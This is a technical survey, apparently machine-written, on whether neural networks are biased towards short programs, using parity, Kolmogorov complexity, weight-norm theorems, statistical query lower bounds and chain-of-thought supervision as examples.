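Parity is a clear example. For three input bits, the parities of 000 to 111, in order, are 01101001. These are the first eight terms of the Thue-Morse sequence, which a program can print by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of the current string with its bits flipped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. Seven doublings give the full table for seven input bits, and twenty give a table of about a million entries. Only the number of doublings in the program changes, so K grows extremely slowly with the number of input bits.

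Parity has a high Lempel-Ziv complexity despite its short program. Its 128-bit table splits into 13 words whether read forwards or backwards, so it scores 13 × 7 = 91. By comparison, a constant function scores 7, and the target in the training experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues scored 84. Under the practical bound, parity should therefore be rare, but only because the bound uses Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of Kolmogorov complexity.

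Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a simplified network for which we can calculate how rare parity is. Each hidden unit has one weight per input, equally likely to be +1, 0 or −1. The unit switches on if every input with weight +1 is 1 and every input with weight −1 is 0, and it ignores inputs with weight 0. The network outputs 1 if any unit is on, and a single coin toss decides whether to reverse the output for every input.

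With seven inputs, this network needs 64 hidden units to represent every function. Parity equals 1 on 64 of the 128 inputs. A unit that ignores any bit is useless for parity, because it also switches on for inputs where parity equals 0. Each unit must therefore use all seven of its weights to pick out a different one of those 64 inputs. This happens with probability 64!/3⁴⁴⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁵. Choosing each of the 128 outputs by coin toss would produce parity with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A random network is less likely to compute parity than coin tosses are, by a factor of about 10⁸⁶.

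This figure does not carry over to standard networks, because their weights are continuous. The obstacle is similar, though, because random ReLU networks favour functions with low sensitivity, and parity has the highest sensitivity possible.

More data can even lower accuracy. Mingard trained the simplified network by a random search that favours weight settings in proportion to how well they fit. It eventually learned the parity of up to four of the seven bits, but never beat chance on six or seven, and on seven its accuracy fell as the training set grew. Four-bit parity, whose full table is 0110100110010110, shows why. A learner that sees the first four entries and prefers the network with the fewest nonzero weights will repeat 0110 and get 4 of the remaining 12 entries right. After eight entries, it will repeat 01101001 and get all eight remaining entries wrong. A learner that preferred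 short programs in general could instead find the doubling rule.

### A bias towards lopsided functions

Part of the simplicity bias has a more modest explanation. Let t be the number of inputs on which a Boolean function outputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues say a function has low entropy if t is close to zero or to the total number of inputs, so that its truth table is mostly zeros or mostly ones.

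They proved that a single unit with n inputs, no threshold and symmetric random weights is equally likely to produce every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of size 2 and 1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. The four choices of sign (+2 and +1, +2 and −1, −2 and +1, −2 and −1) give t = 3, 2, 1 and 0. With n inputs, each of the 2ⁿ choices of signs also gives a different t, and all choices are equally likely.

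With seven inputs, every t therefore has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. The unit can compute seven functions with t = 1, which have a probability of 1/896 each on average. For each t near 64, the same 1/128 is divided among far more functions. This proves that a bias exists, which the coding-theorem argument only assumes. In the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias.

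Entropy cannot be the whole explanation. The function that copies its first input and the parity of all seven inputs both have t = 64, but a single unit can compute only the first. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this more broadly by using only targets with t = 64. Their network's test error still varied widely and tended to rise with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### Architectures that prefer complexity

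In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed that some networks with short descriptions lack the bias, so it does not follow from the coding theorem alone. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the outputs by frequency, polynomial degree and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures were closely correlated.

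ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger, although many of the weights were larger than those normally used to start training. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Width had no effect. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, made complexity almost independent of weight scale.

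Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Its parameter-function map nevertheless has a short description. The bias towards simple functions therefore depends on particular components, many of which engineers adopted for other reasons.

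### Is "Kolmogorov-simple" the right name?

Researchers disagree about what to call this bias. *Sometimes less is more*, for example, summarizes the work of Mingard and colleagues as a claim about low Kolmogorov complexity (K). The argument for this name is that the coding theorem concerns K itself. If a function occupies a large share of the weight settings, most details of the weights are redundant, so the function has low K. Several proxies for K also give the same qualitative result.

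The case against is that smoothness, low sensitivity and repetition all make a function compressible, so a bias towards any of them would look like a bias towards low K. A compressible function need not have any of these properties, however. A preference for smooth functions helps a network fill in values between its training examples, but does little to help it discover a rule such as the Thue-Morse doubling.

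Those who defend the name can accept that networks barely favor some functions with short programs, such as copying a binary number. A program can do this with a single loop, but a fully connected network has to learn the connection for each position separately. If all its training examples are odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, so the data don't distinguish copying that bit from always outputting 1. Copying is also a very smooth function, so "smooth" is not an accurate name for the bias either.

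No computable learner can favour short programs without exception. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. The program never learns this sequence, although another program only slightly longer can print it. The argument applies to a neural network together with its training procedure.

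The functions that random networks often compute are therefore Kolmogorov-simple, but Kolmogorov simplicity is a misleading way to predict which functions they will compute. Training with a penalty on large weights might come closer to a bias towards short programs, as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues, but the experiments with random weights do not establish such a bias.

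## Could training a network amount to searching for the shortest program?

Training usually adds a bias that random weights do not have. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favors networks that fit the data with small weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves that for one kind of network, the size of the smallest weights that compute a function reflects the length of its shortest program. If training found those weights, it would also find something close to the shortest program.

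### Musat's theorem

The theorem concerns looped transformers. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and a looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. Its working space grows by one position on each pass. Every weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size.

Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of |weight|ᵖ over all the weights, with p at least 1. For p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay traditionally penalizes. Musat proves that for any function f from strings to strings that some program computes,

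min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The minimum runs over all looped transformers of this kind that compute f, whatever their size, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The left side is in units of δᵖ, the contribution of one weight of the smallest non-zero size. If K(f) is 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, the right side is 2²⁰/20, or about 52,400 units.

Half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network costs N units. Each non-zero weight costs at least one unit, so at most N weights are non-zero. Deleting every neuron that receives no non-zero weight leaves about N neurons, so log₂ N bits are enough to give a weight's position within its row. The number of non-zero weights in each row and the values of those weights take only a constant times N further bits. A fixed program that simulates looped transformers can then read this list and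 compute f. Therefore

K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + constant × N.

With N = 65,536, for example, each position takes 16 bits, and all the positions together take 2²⁰ bits.

The other half turns a program into a network, which requires storing the program's bits in few nonzero weights. At fixed precision, a weight's position can hold much more information than its value. Musat therefore takes a large square block of weights, nearly all zero, and encodes the program in the choice of which weights equal δ. Two counters track a row and a column, and a small circuit reads one entry of the block on each pass through the loop. The rest of the network simulates a universal computer that runs the program. This simulator is the same size for every f, so its share of the nonzero weights becomes negligible as programs get longer.

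The two sides of the formula converge slowly. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, the construction in the proof uses about 387,000 non-zero weights, more than seven times the 52,400 given by the formula. A better construction might need fewer, but at realistic sizes the theorem describes a trend and does not give a usable count of weights.

### Why the network has to loop

A network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of successive steps on every input of a given length, whereas a short program can repeat a loop a billion times. Consider the function that treats its n-bit input as a program, runs it for 2ⁿ steps, and reports whether it has stopped. A short program can compute this function, but any method of computing it provably takes exponential time. A fixed-depth transformer's work grows only with about the square of the input length, so at ordinary numerical precision, no setting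 of its weights computes the function for all inputs.

Even for inputs of a fixed length, a network without a loop may need separate weights for every repetition of a step. The number of weights then grows with the program's running time as well as its length.

Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is another form of looping, because the model reads its own output back in. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks that can simulate any computer and have weights of fixed precision.

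### Circuits instead of programs

Networks without loops are more naturally compared with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which do not loop either. The obvious circuit for the parity of 1,000 bits has about 4,000 gates. For 10,000 bits it has about 40,000, while the length of a program for parity barely changes. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections.

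The functions in Jacot's theory output real numbers, so a circuit can only approximate them, and it needs more gates as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the number of gates grows like ε^(−γ) with γ greater than 2, the functions that stay within a given limit on gates form a convex set, up to a constant factor, so an average of such functions also roughly stays within the limit. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because the number of random samples needed to estimate an average grows like ε^(−2). Researchers have treated finding the smallest circuit as a typical case for brute-force search since the 1950s, so convexity is encouraging because a downhill search on a convex problem cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

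The theory measures a network by R, the sum of each weight's size multiplied by its influence on the output. (The proof uses a stricter version of this sum.) One can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by no more than ε, so a network with a small R corresponds to a small circuit. A small circuit can also be turned into a network with a small R, but the two conversions do not match exactly, so minimizing R guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the optimal size. If the smallest possible circuit has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows one with about a million.

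This result is weaker than Musat's because it concerns circuits instead of programs and because R is not the quantity that ordinary weight decay penalizes. But it covers networks that do not loop. Jacot also hopes to use convexity in future work to prove that gradient descent reaches an approximately smallest circuit.

### Does training reach the minimum?

Musat shows that, with the right strength of weight decay, the network with the lowest total of loss and penalty among all possible networks compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code. In the example above, the right strength is about 20 bits per unit, so that the penalty for 52,400 units equals the program's 2²⁰ bits. The result concerns this global optimum, and Musat lists the lack of any analysis of training itself as a limitation.

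No training procedure can always find the smallest weights that print a given string. The size of those weights would give the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, to within a ratio that approaches 1, and the argument that no program can compute K also rules out approximations this good. Gradient descent must therefore fall short on some data, but theory alone does not establish how far short it falls on ordinary problems.

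In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues measured the shortfall on one problem. They wanted a training objective for transformers whose minimum would stay within a constant number of bits of the best two-part code as the network's size limits increase. This guarantee is stronger than Musat's, in which the ratio approaches 1 but the difference in bits can keep growing.

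They first proved that such an objective exists. A compiler can produce transformer weights that act as an interpreter, reading the program from extra inputs that come before the real one. One can then count the weights that run a program z of length |z| as |z| bits. More layers let the program run longer, and more extra inputs let it use more memory.

This code has no description for other weights, so gradient descent cannot use it. Shaw and colleagues therefore built a smooth version, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves. Weights that cluster tightly around a few shared values have short descriptions, and weights that can vary freely without changing the output need almost no description. The proof for this version requires all layers to share the same weights, which is again a form of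 looping.

The researchers tested the smooth objective on parity, using longer sequences for testing than for training:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

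The objective strongly favoured the right network, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not come close to finding it. In a smaller experiment, where a two-layer network had to copy its input, the several bell curves of the shared prior collapsed into one, so the clusters that would have shortened the description never formed. The same collapse may explain the larger failure. Better optimization might fix this, and parity is an unusually hard test. Still, the experiment shows that penalizing description length directly does not ensure that gradient descent finds a short description.

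### Averaging over all networks

Other results replace the single best network with a Bayesian learner, which keeps every possible network and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. This learner is modeled on Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers all programs and that no computer can run exactly. Solomonoff induction gives a program of length ℓ an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ) and updates the weights as data arrive. If a program with complexity K generates the data, the predictor's total excess error is at most about K bits.

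Lucius Bushnaq of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, derived a similar bound for networks in 2025. The learner starts with equal belief in all weight settings within some region of volume V. It predicts yes-or-no labels by averaging the predictions of all the settings, and updates after each label. Choose any setting w, and let V_ε be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. After n labels,

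total error of the learner ≤ total error of w + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

The learner initially gives the settings that match w a total probability of V_ε/V. Each of these settings gives the observed labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w gives them. The learner's probability for the labels is an average over all settings, so it is at least the contribution from the matching ones, and taking −log₂ gives the bound. If the matching settings fill a fraction 2^(−1000) of the volume, the last term, log₂(V/V_ε), is 1,000 bits, or only 0.001 bits per label over a million labels.

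The bound holds even if the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution, as when the learner sees animals photographed outdoors and then indoors. But it limits only the total error, so a large part of the 1,000 bits could come just after the change of setting. It also assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels.

The term log₂(V/V_ε) plays the role that program length plays in Solomonoff induction, but the two need not be close in value. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner using programs can do about as well as one using networks, apart from the extra bits needed to describe the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks the converse, that networks can do nearly as well as programs, is probably false for architectures in general. Transformers with chain of thought seemed promising because they can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, but Bushnaq could not prove the converse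 for them. It is hard to ensure that unused weights don't disturb the simulated computation, whatever their values, and each attempted proof counted several bits for every bit of program.

Musat found related problems when trying to extend the theorem from the smallest weights to a probability distribution over all weights. Suppose one draws every weight independently and the looped transformer grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the large networks in the first case could still favour short programs.

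Defining a distribution directly instead, by dividing a function's probability by a fixed factor for every unit of weight it needs, fails because complex functions are too numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. At K = 2²⁰, each needs only about 52,400 units of weight, so the factor would have to be about 2²⁰ per unit to keep their total probability small. At K = 2⁴⁰, it would have to be about 2⁴⁰, so no fixed factor works. Musat therefore thinks common distributions over weights are unlikely to reproduce Solomonoff's distribution over programs, even though the best network corresponds to the best program.

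### Training on the outputs of random programs

A network could also acquire a bias toward short programs from its training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) fed random bits to a universal computer as programs and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A given program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs produce most of the training data. The best predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, or a computable version of it when the programs' length, running time and output are limited.

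Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers also sampled programs from a distribution that made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that this amounts to switching to a different universal computer. Their convergence result assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. They call both assumptions "unrealistic".

The experiments used transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence while updating an internal memory. Larger models predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs did well on other tasks too. When each symbol's probabilities depended only on a limited number of preceding symbols, large models of both types matched the best possible predictor.

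Grau-Moya and colleagues provide evidence about the solutions gradient descent reaches, which the theorems on optima and Bayesian averages do not. But the sequences on which they confirmed optimal prediction are far simpler than the outputs of arbitrary programs. And because the training data already favoured short programs, success does not show that gradient descent would favour them on other data.

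### Deep learning as program synthesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) proposes that these ideas describe ordinary training. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data, and defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each work on a few inputs. Furman presents the hypothesis as a synthesis of views common among researchers at leading AI companies, not as an established result.

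The most direct evidence comes from studying the internals of trained networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. In a case of grokking, a small transformer trained on modular addition eventually learned a method based on trigonometry. Furman acknowledges that such clean cases are rare, but argues that this may be due to flaws in the tools used to interpret networks.

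Furman also cites an experiment in which the same network generalized from real image labels but could memorize random ones. On this account, the network generalizes from real labels because training finds a short program that produces them, and it memorizes random labels because no such program exists. But a preference for low frequencies or low rank could also explain the result, so the experiment doesn't show that training favors short programs in particular.

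Furman describes two gaps in the hypothesis at length. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so there is no obvious point at which a gradually changing network switches from one program to another. It is also unclear how small local steps could succeed at a search that takes exponential time by known general methods. Furman speculates that simpler programs may lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, and doubts that the choice of optimizer is fundamental. Dragutinović and colleagues' comparison of SGD with simplified Muon counts against the view that the optimizer is not fundamental, since both fitted the training pairings but only SGD found the shared rule.

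Readers raised several objections in the comments. One, who had done a doctorate in a program synthesis laboratory, at first took the argument to be only the familiar point that programs can be treated as elaborate curves. Furman replied that fitting a polynomial is not a search over programs in any interesting sense, and that the surprising claim is that a very general search works despite the number of possibilities. The reader found this less surprising than Furman did, and expected networks to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

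Another commenter pointed out that all networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights, so training cannot literally search for shorter ones, and suggested talking about simple functions instead. Furman answered that gradient descent depends on how the weights compute a function, because two networks that compute the same function can still change differently under further training. The commenter also noted that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) affect how well networks generalize. A universal preference for short programs would not obviously explain this, although on small data sets the choice of universal computer could matter just as much.

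The most serious objection is that gradient descent cannot find some functions in a reasonable time, even though a Bayesian learner can identify them. Furman agrees that parities and pseudorandom functions are examples. Furman thinks the Bayesian account may be about 80% of the explanation, with the rest depending on how training moves through the space of weights. For a function such as parity, though, that movement determines whether the network learns anything.

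## Which short programs does gradient descent provably fail to find?

Parity is the standard example of a short program that gradient descent fails to find. Several theorems explain this failure by starting from the fact that a gradient is an average over examples, and the choice of parity function barely changes that average.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Let N(x) be the network's output and y the correct label, +1 or −1. For the squared loss ½(N(x) − y)², the gradient averaged over all inputs is

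average of N(x)∇N(x) − average of y∇N(x),

where ∇N lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The labels appear only in the second term, which measures how strongly they correlate with each entry of ∇N. Training learns about the target only through these correlations.

Suppose the input is 100 coin tosses, each written as +1 or −1, and the target is the product of an unknown 50 of them. There are about 10²⁹ such products, called parities. Any two are uncorrelated, because multiplying them gives the parity of the tosses that appear in only one of them, which is +1 as often as −1. The squares of any function's correlations with all these parities therefore add up to at most the function's own average square. If an entry of ∇N has an average square of 1, its squared correlation with a typical target is at most about 10⁻²⁹. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m,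 so detecting this correlation would take about 10²⁹ examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a general form of this bound in 2017, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on it.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that even a guess with 49 of the 50 positions right has zero correlation with the labels, the same as a guess with none right. A learner that relies on such correlations therefore has to search through the subsets almost exhaustively.

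### The statistical query bound

A statistical query algorithm learns from approximate averages instead of individual examples. Each query specifies a bounded function of the input and label, and the answer is that function's average, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with approximate gradients fits this description because the gradient is such an average, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), most other known learning techniques fit it too. Gaussian elimination is an exception because it works with individual examples.

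Michael Kearns introduced this model in the 1990s and proved that parity is hard to learn in it. Suppose the oracle answers every query as if the labels were coin tosses. For queries with values between −1 and 1, this answer is within τ of the correct value for all but at most 1/τ² parities. With τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 10²⁹ candidates, so narrowing them down to one takes about 10²³ queries.

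*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for SGD that reads each example's gradient to b bits of precision. To learn every parity of k out of n bits, SGD needs at least about √C(n,k)/2ᵇ examples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose the k bits. At 32-bit precision, the bound for 50 of 100 bits is about 74,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor. For 10 of 100 bits it is less than one, so the bound is useless.

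In practice, training fails on the smaller parity anyway. Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of a 10-bit parity hidden among 100 bits. The model fitted every training example but scored 50.7% on new ones. Trying programs in order of length and keeping the first that fits the same examples would guarantee at least 99.5% accuracy, but it would take far too long.

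Shoshani and Shamir describe two weaknesses of the query bound. First, it allows errors chosen adversarially to hide the target, whereas the errors in real gradients are random. Second, it shows only that for any learner, some parity in the family is hard. It does not cover a particular function such as the parity of all the bits, because a statistical query algorithm can output that function without making any queries, but neural networks still fail to learn it.

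### A proof for any fixed large parity

Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They measured success by

F(θ) = −average of N(x)p(x),

where p is the parity of a fixed set S of the d input bits. A useless network, such as one that always outputs zero, has F = 0, and a network that computes the parity has F = −1. A layer of |S| + 1 units is enough to reach −1. Parity depends only on how many of the bits in S are ones, so the units can add up those bits and build a zigzag that changes direction at each count.

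Training starts from Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, and each step adds Gaussian noise of the same size. The theorem requires d ≥ 30 and

|S| ≥ 72 × max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))},

where n is the number of units and T the number of steps. Then, except with probability at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)e^(−|S|/18), the final F is within e^(−|S|/18) of zero.

The theorem applies to the parity of all 3,000 bits with 3,001 units, σ = 1 and a million steps, because the right side of the condition is about 2,264. After those steps, F is within 4 × 10⁻⁷³ of zero. With a step size of 1, the chance of an exception is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The same bound holds for a network of 1,000 units, but that network is too narrow for the construction that computes this parity. The added noise is not what prevents learning, because reducing σ to a millionth leaves the bound unchanged and the chance of an exception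 negligible.

A ReLU unit is on when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. The proof bounds the correlation between this on/off pattern and parity, because the gradient depends on it. For random Gaussian weights, the probability that two inputs both switch a unit on depends only on how much the inputs overlap. When this probability is written as a sum of powers of the overlap, only the |S|-th and higher powers contribute to the correlation with parity. These terms are small enough that the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−|S|/4).

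The gradient is therefore tiny at nearly all weight settings, and training behaves like a random walk driven by the added noise. Such a walk is very unlikely to enter the small regions where the gradient is large, so the weights remain effectively random.

This argument also explains the exception for starting weights of exactly ±1. The on/off pattern of a vote that counts 1,001 bits equally has a correlation of about 0.013 in size with their parity, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. Reversing a weight's sign has the same effect as flipping its bit, which can change only the sign of the correlation, so the correlation is equally strong for every unit with ±1 weights. With Gaussian weights, the typical correlation is below 10⁻⁵³. Abbe and colleagues proved that the exception survives Gaussian noise of size up to order 1/d in the starting weights and disappears once the noise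 exceeds some constant. They left the range in between open.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and the loss F, with gradients averaged over all inputs. Shoshani and Shamir also proved a result for the squared loss, but only for a single unit. They conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures.

### Parity at practical sizes

With a million steps and σ = 1, the theorem applies only to parities of more than about 2,200 bits. Real training fails on far smaller ones. *Sometimes less is more*, from October 2026, compares multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of fully connected layers, with small transformers on learning the parity of half of the d input bits.

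The MLPs reliably learned up to d = 16 from 8,000 examples and up to d = 22 from 80,000. There are 12,870 possible subsets at d = 16, 705,432 at d = 22 and about 155 million at d = 30, so even exhaustive search is feasible at the smaller sizes. At d = 16, the 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the possible inputs, so the networks did more than memorize them. At small sizes, training can find parity rather than one of the many unstructured functions that also fit the data.

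Transformers, by contrast, did best with 8,000 examples when given 10,000 training steps, and additional examples made them worse. With 80,000 examples at d = 18, they scored only 50.6% even on the training data. With fresh examples at every step, they failed above d = 10. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, they learned d = 18 perfectly from 80,000 examples, so the earlier failure came from too few steps.

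Transformers did better than MLPs when labels were randomly flipped, but worse on larger parities. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different learning rates and regularization.

Another test combined one perfectly predictive parity with five short parities that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the MLPs and transformers mostly failed to use the perfect parity when it involved ten or more bits, although they fitted the training data almost completely. Fresh examples helped the MLPs but often hurt the transformers. Given enough data, a learner that found the shortest description of it would choose the perfect parity.

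### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, looked for a property of a task that determines whether a transformer can start to learn it. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, carry non-negligible information about the answer. Information is non-negligible if it shrinks no faster than a fixed inverse power of the input length.

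The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n points, which form either one loop or two equal loops, and the task is to decide whether two given points are connected. A short program can follow the edges from one point until it reaches the other or returns to the start. But any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n ≥ 7 within 100,000 training steps.

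Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently do better than chance on a task exactly when its globality degree stays bounded as inputs grow. They proved that these transformers can't do so when the degree is unbounded, but only for a variant of the cycle task with either one loop or three.

The globality degree is k for the parity of k out of n bits when k is at most n/2, but it is as low as possible for the parity of all n bits, because the count of ones alone gives the answer. The conjecture therefore predicts that transformers can make progress on full parity in a reasonable time. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns networks with a layer of Gaussian weights, which, unlike an attention layer, cannot average all the bits with equal weight. Singhal and colleagues found that transformers performed near chance on the full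 parity of 100 bits, but they trained them on only 200 examples, so their result does not settle whether the prediction holds.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random. With a 128-bit key, its program is short, since it consists of the key and a fixed algorithm. A learner with unlimited computing power could find the key from only slightly more than 128 labels by trying every possible key.

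By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a table of real coin tosses, even if it chooses which inputs to look up. A learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could distinguish them, because nothing can predict unseen coin tosses. So no efficient learner can succeed for a randomly chosen key, whether or not it uses gradients. Only parity shows a weakness specific to gradient methods, because Gaussian elimination learns it easily.

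In one task, Singhal and colleagues used parities computed from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, as labels. No method they tested scored above 54%, including one in which a language model proposed programs and a computer checked them. This fits the theory but does not prove that SHA-256 is unlearnable.

Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem. The parity results and the theorem on the cycle task don't depend on this assumption, because they restrict how the learner receives information or how the network trains.

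None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation does not rule out one-way functions, because nobody has shown that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time.

### Networks built to run another learner

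Abbe and Sandon, whose work Shoshani and Shamir discuss, show that SGD can learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights are contrived enough. The network acts as a general-purpose computer, and its training steps carry out Gaussian elimination. The same approach can emulate other efficient learners. The query bound does not apply because precise gradients on small batches give SGD access to individual examples, while a statistical query returns only a noisy average.

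The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore false without conditions on the network or the precision of the gradients. But the designer of the contrived network built the learning algorithm into it, so we can infer little about ordinary training from its success. Even this network could not learn pseudorandom functions, assuming they exist, because it can only run efficient learning algorithms.

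### Supplying the intermediate steps

Gradient descent can learn parity easily if the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki break the parity of k bits into a tree of products. The lowest level multiplies pairs of bits, the next multiplies pairs of those products, and so on up to the answer. A one-layer transformer writes out each product in turn as a chain of thought. If training supplies the correct earlier products at each step, the transformer provably learns parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than d² examples.

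This is because each step now has a strong signal. The product of the right two inputs matches the step's label on every example, while the product of a wrong pair matches about half the time. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 relevant bits out of 64, but the last step in the tree has only 4,371 possible pairs.

In experiments of this size with 100,000 examples, a transformer trained only on final answers did no better than chance, while one that received the correct earlier products solved the task. Without those products, errors built up along the chain and training became unstable, even though the loss still covered every intermediate step. Training succeeded again with an added check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

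Letting a transformer write intermediate steps does not help by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their cycle theorem to transformers that can write intermediate tokens but receive no guidance on what to write. When the model is guided to write a running product, parity's globality degree falls to 2, because each step needs only the previous product and the next bit.

The format of the steps also affects whether the network learns a rule that works on longer inputs. On the cycle task, a transformer trained on searches of 6 steps failed on searches of 12. It succeeded when each new step was computed from only the question and the previous step, which encouraged it to learn one reusable operation. With a similar format, a transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits worked on parities of up to 50 or 55 bits.

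These results weaken the claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity, but they do not show that it can find the program without help. The intermediate labels reveal which bits matter and how to combine them, so whoever writes the labels must already know the program.

### Learning from easy examples first

Easier examples can help in a similar way, without spelling out the steps of each hard example. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with k hidden permutations (reorderings) of N objects. Each example gives k more permutations and a starting object. The answer is the object reached by applying a hidden permutation, then a given one, and alternating through all k pairs. With five objects and k = 16, the hidden permutations take only about 110 bits to describe.

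A statistical query algorithm that sees only full compositions needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. But if training starts with single pairs and doubles the length at each stage, gradient descent provably succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in N and k. Each transformer layer learns to join two of the shorter compositions that the layer below has learned. In an experiment, five layers learned the composition of 16 pairs in five stages.

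Wang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of lengths also works, without ordering the examples, because a layer receives almost no signal until the layer below has learned its part. A more standard transformer learned compositions of four pairs when trained on a mixture of lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained only on length four. The transformer in their proof has about log₂ k layers. The belief that similar tasks require this depth rests on a conjecture about parallel computation, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

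The same distinction matters for data produced by a chain of causes. If the data include every intermediate variable, a network can learn each causal mechanism separately, much as the transformer learned each product in the parity tree. If they include only the first cause and the final effect, the network has to learn the whole composition at once, and it may fail even when every mechanism is simple.

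## Why is the rule of Conway's Game of Life hard to train?

Parity is hard to learn by ordinary training because small groups of input bits don't help predict the answer. The rule of Conway's Game of Life is also short, and many small groups of its input bits do help predict the answer, yet the smallest networks that can compute the rule usually fail to learn it. Wider networks and networks with other activation functions learn it easily, so the difficulty comes mostly from the choice of network.

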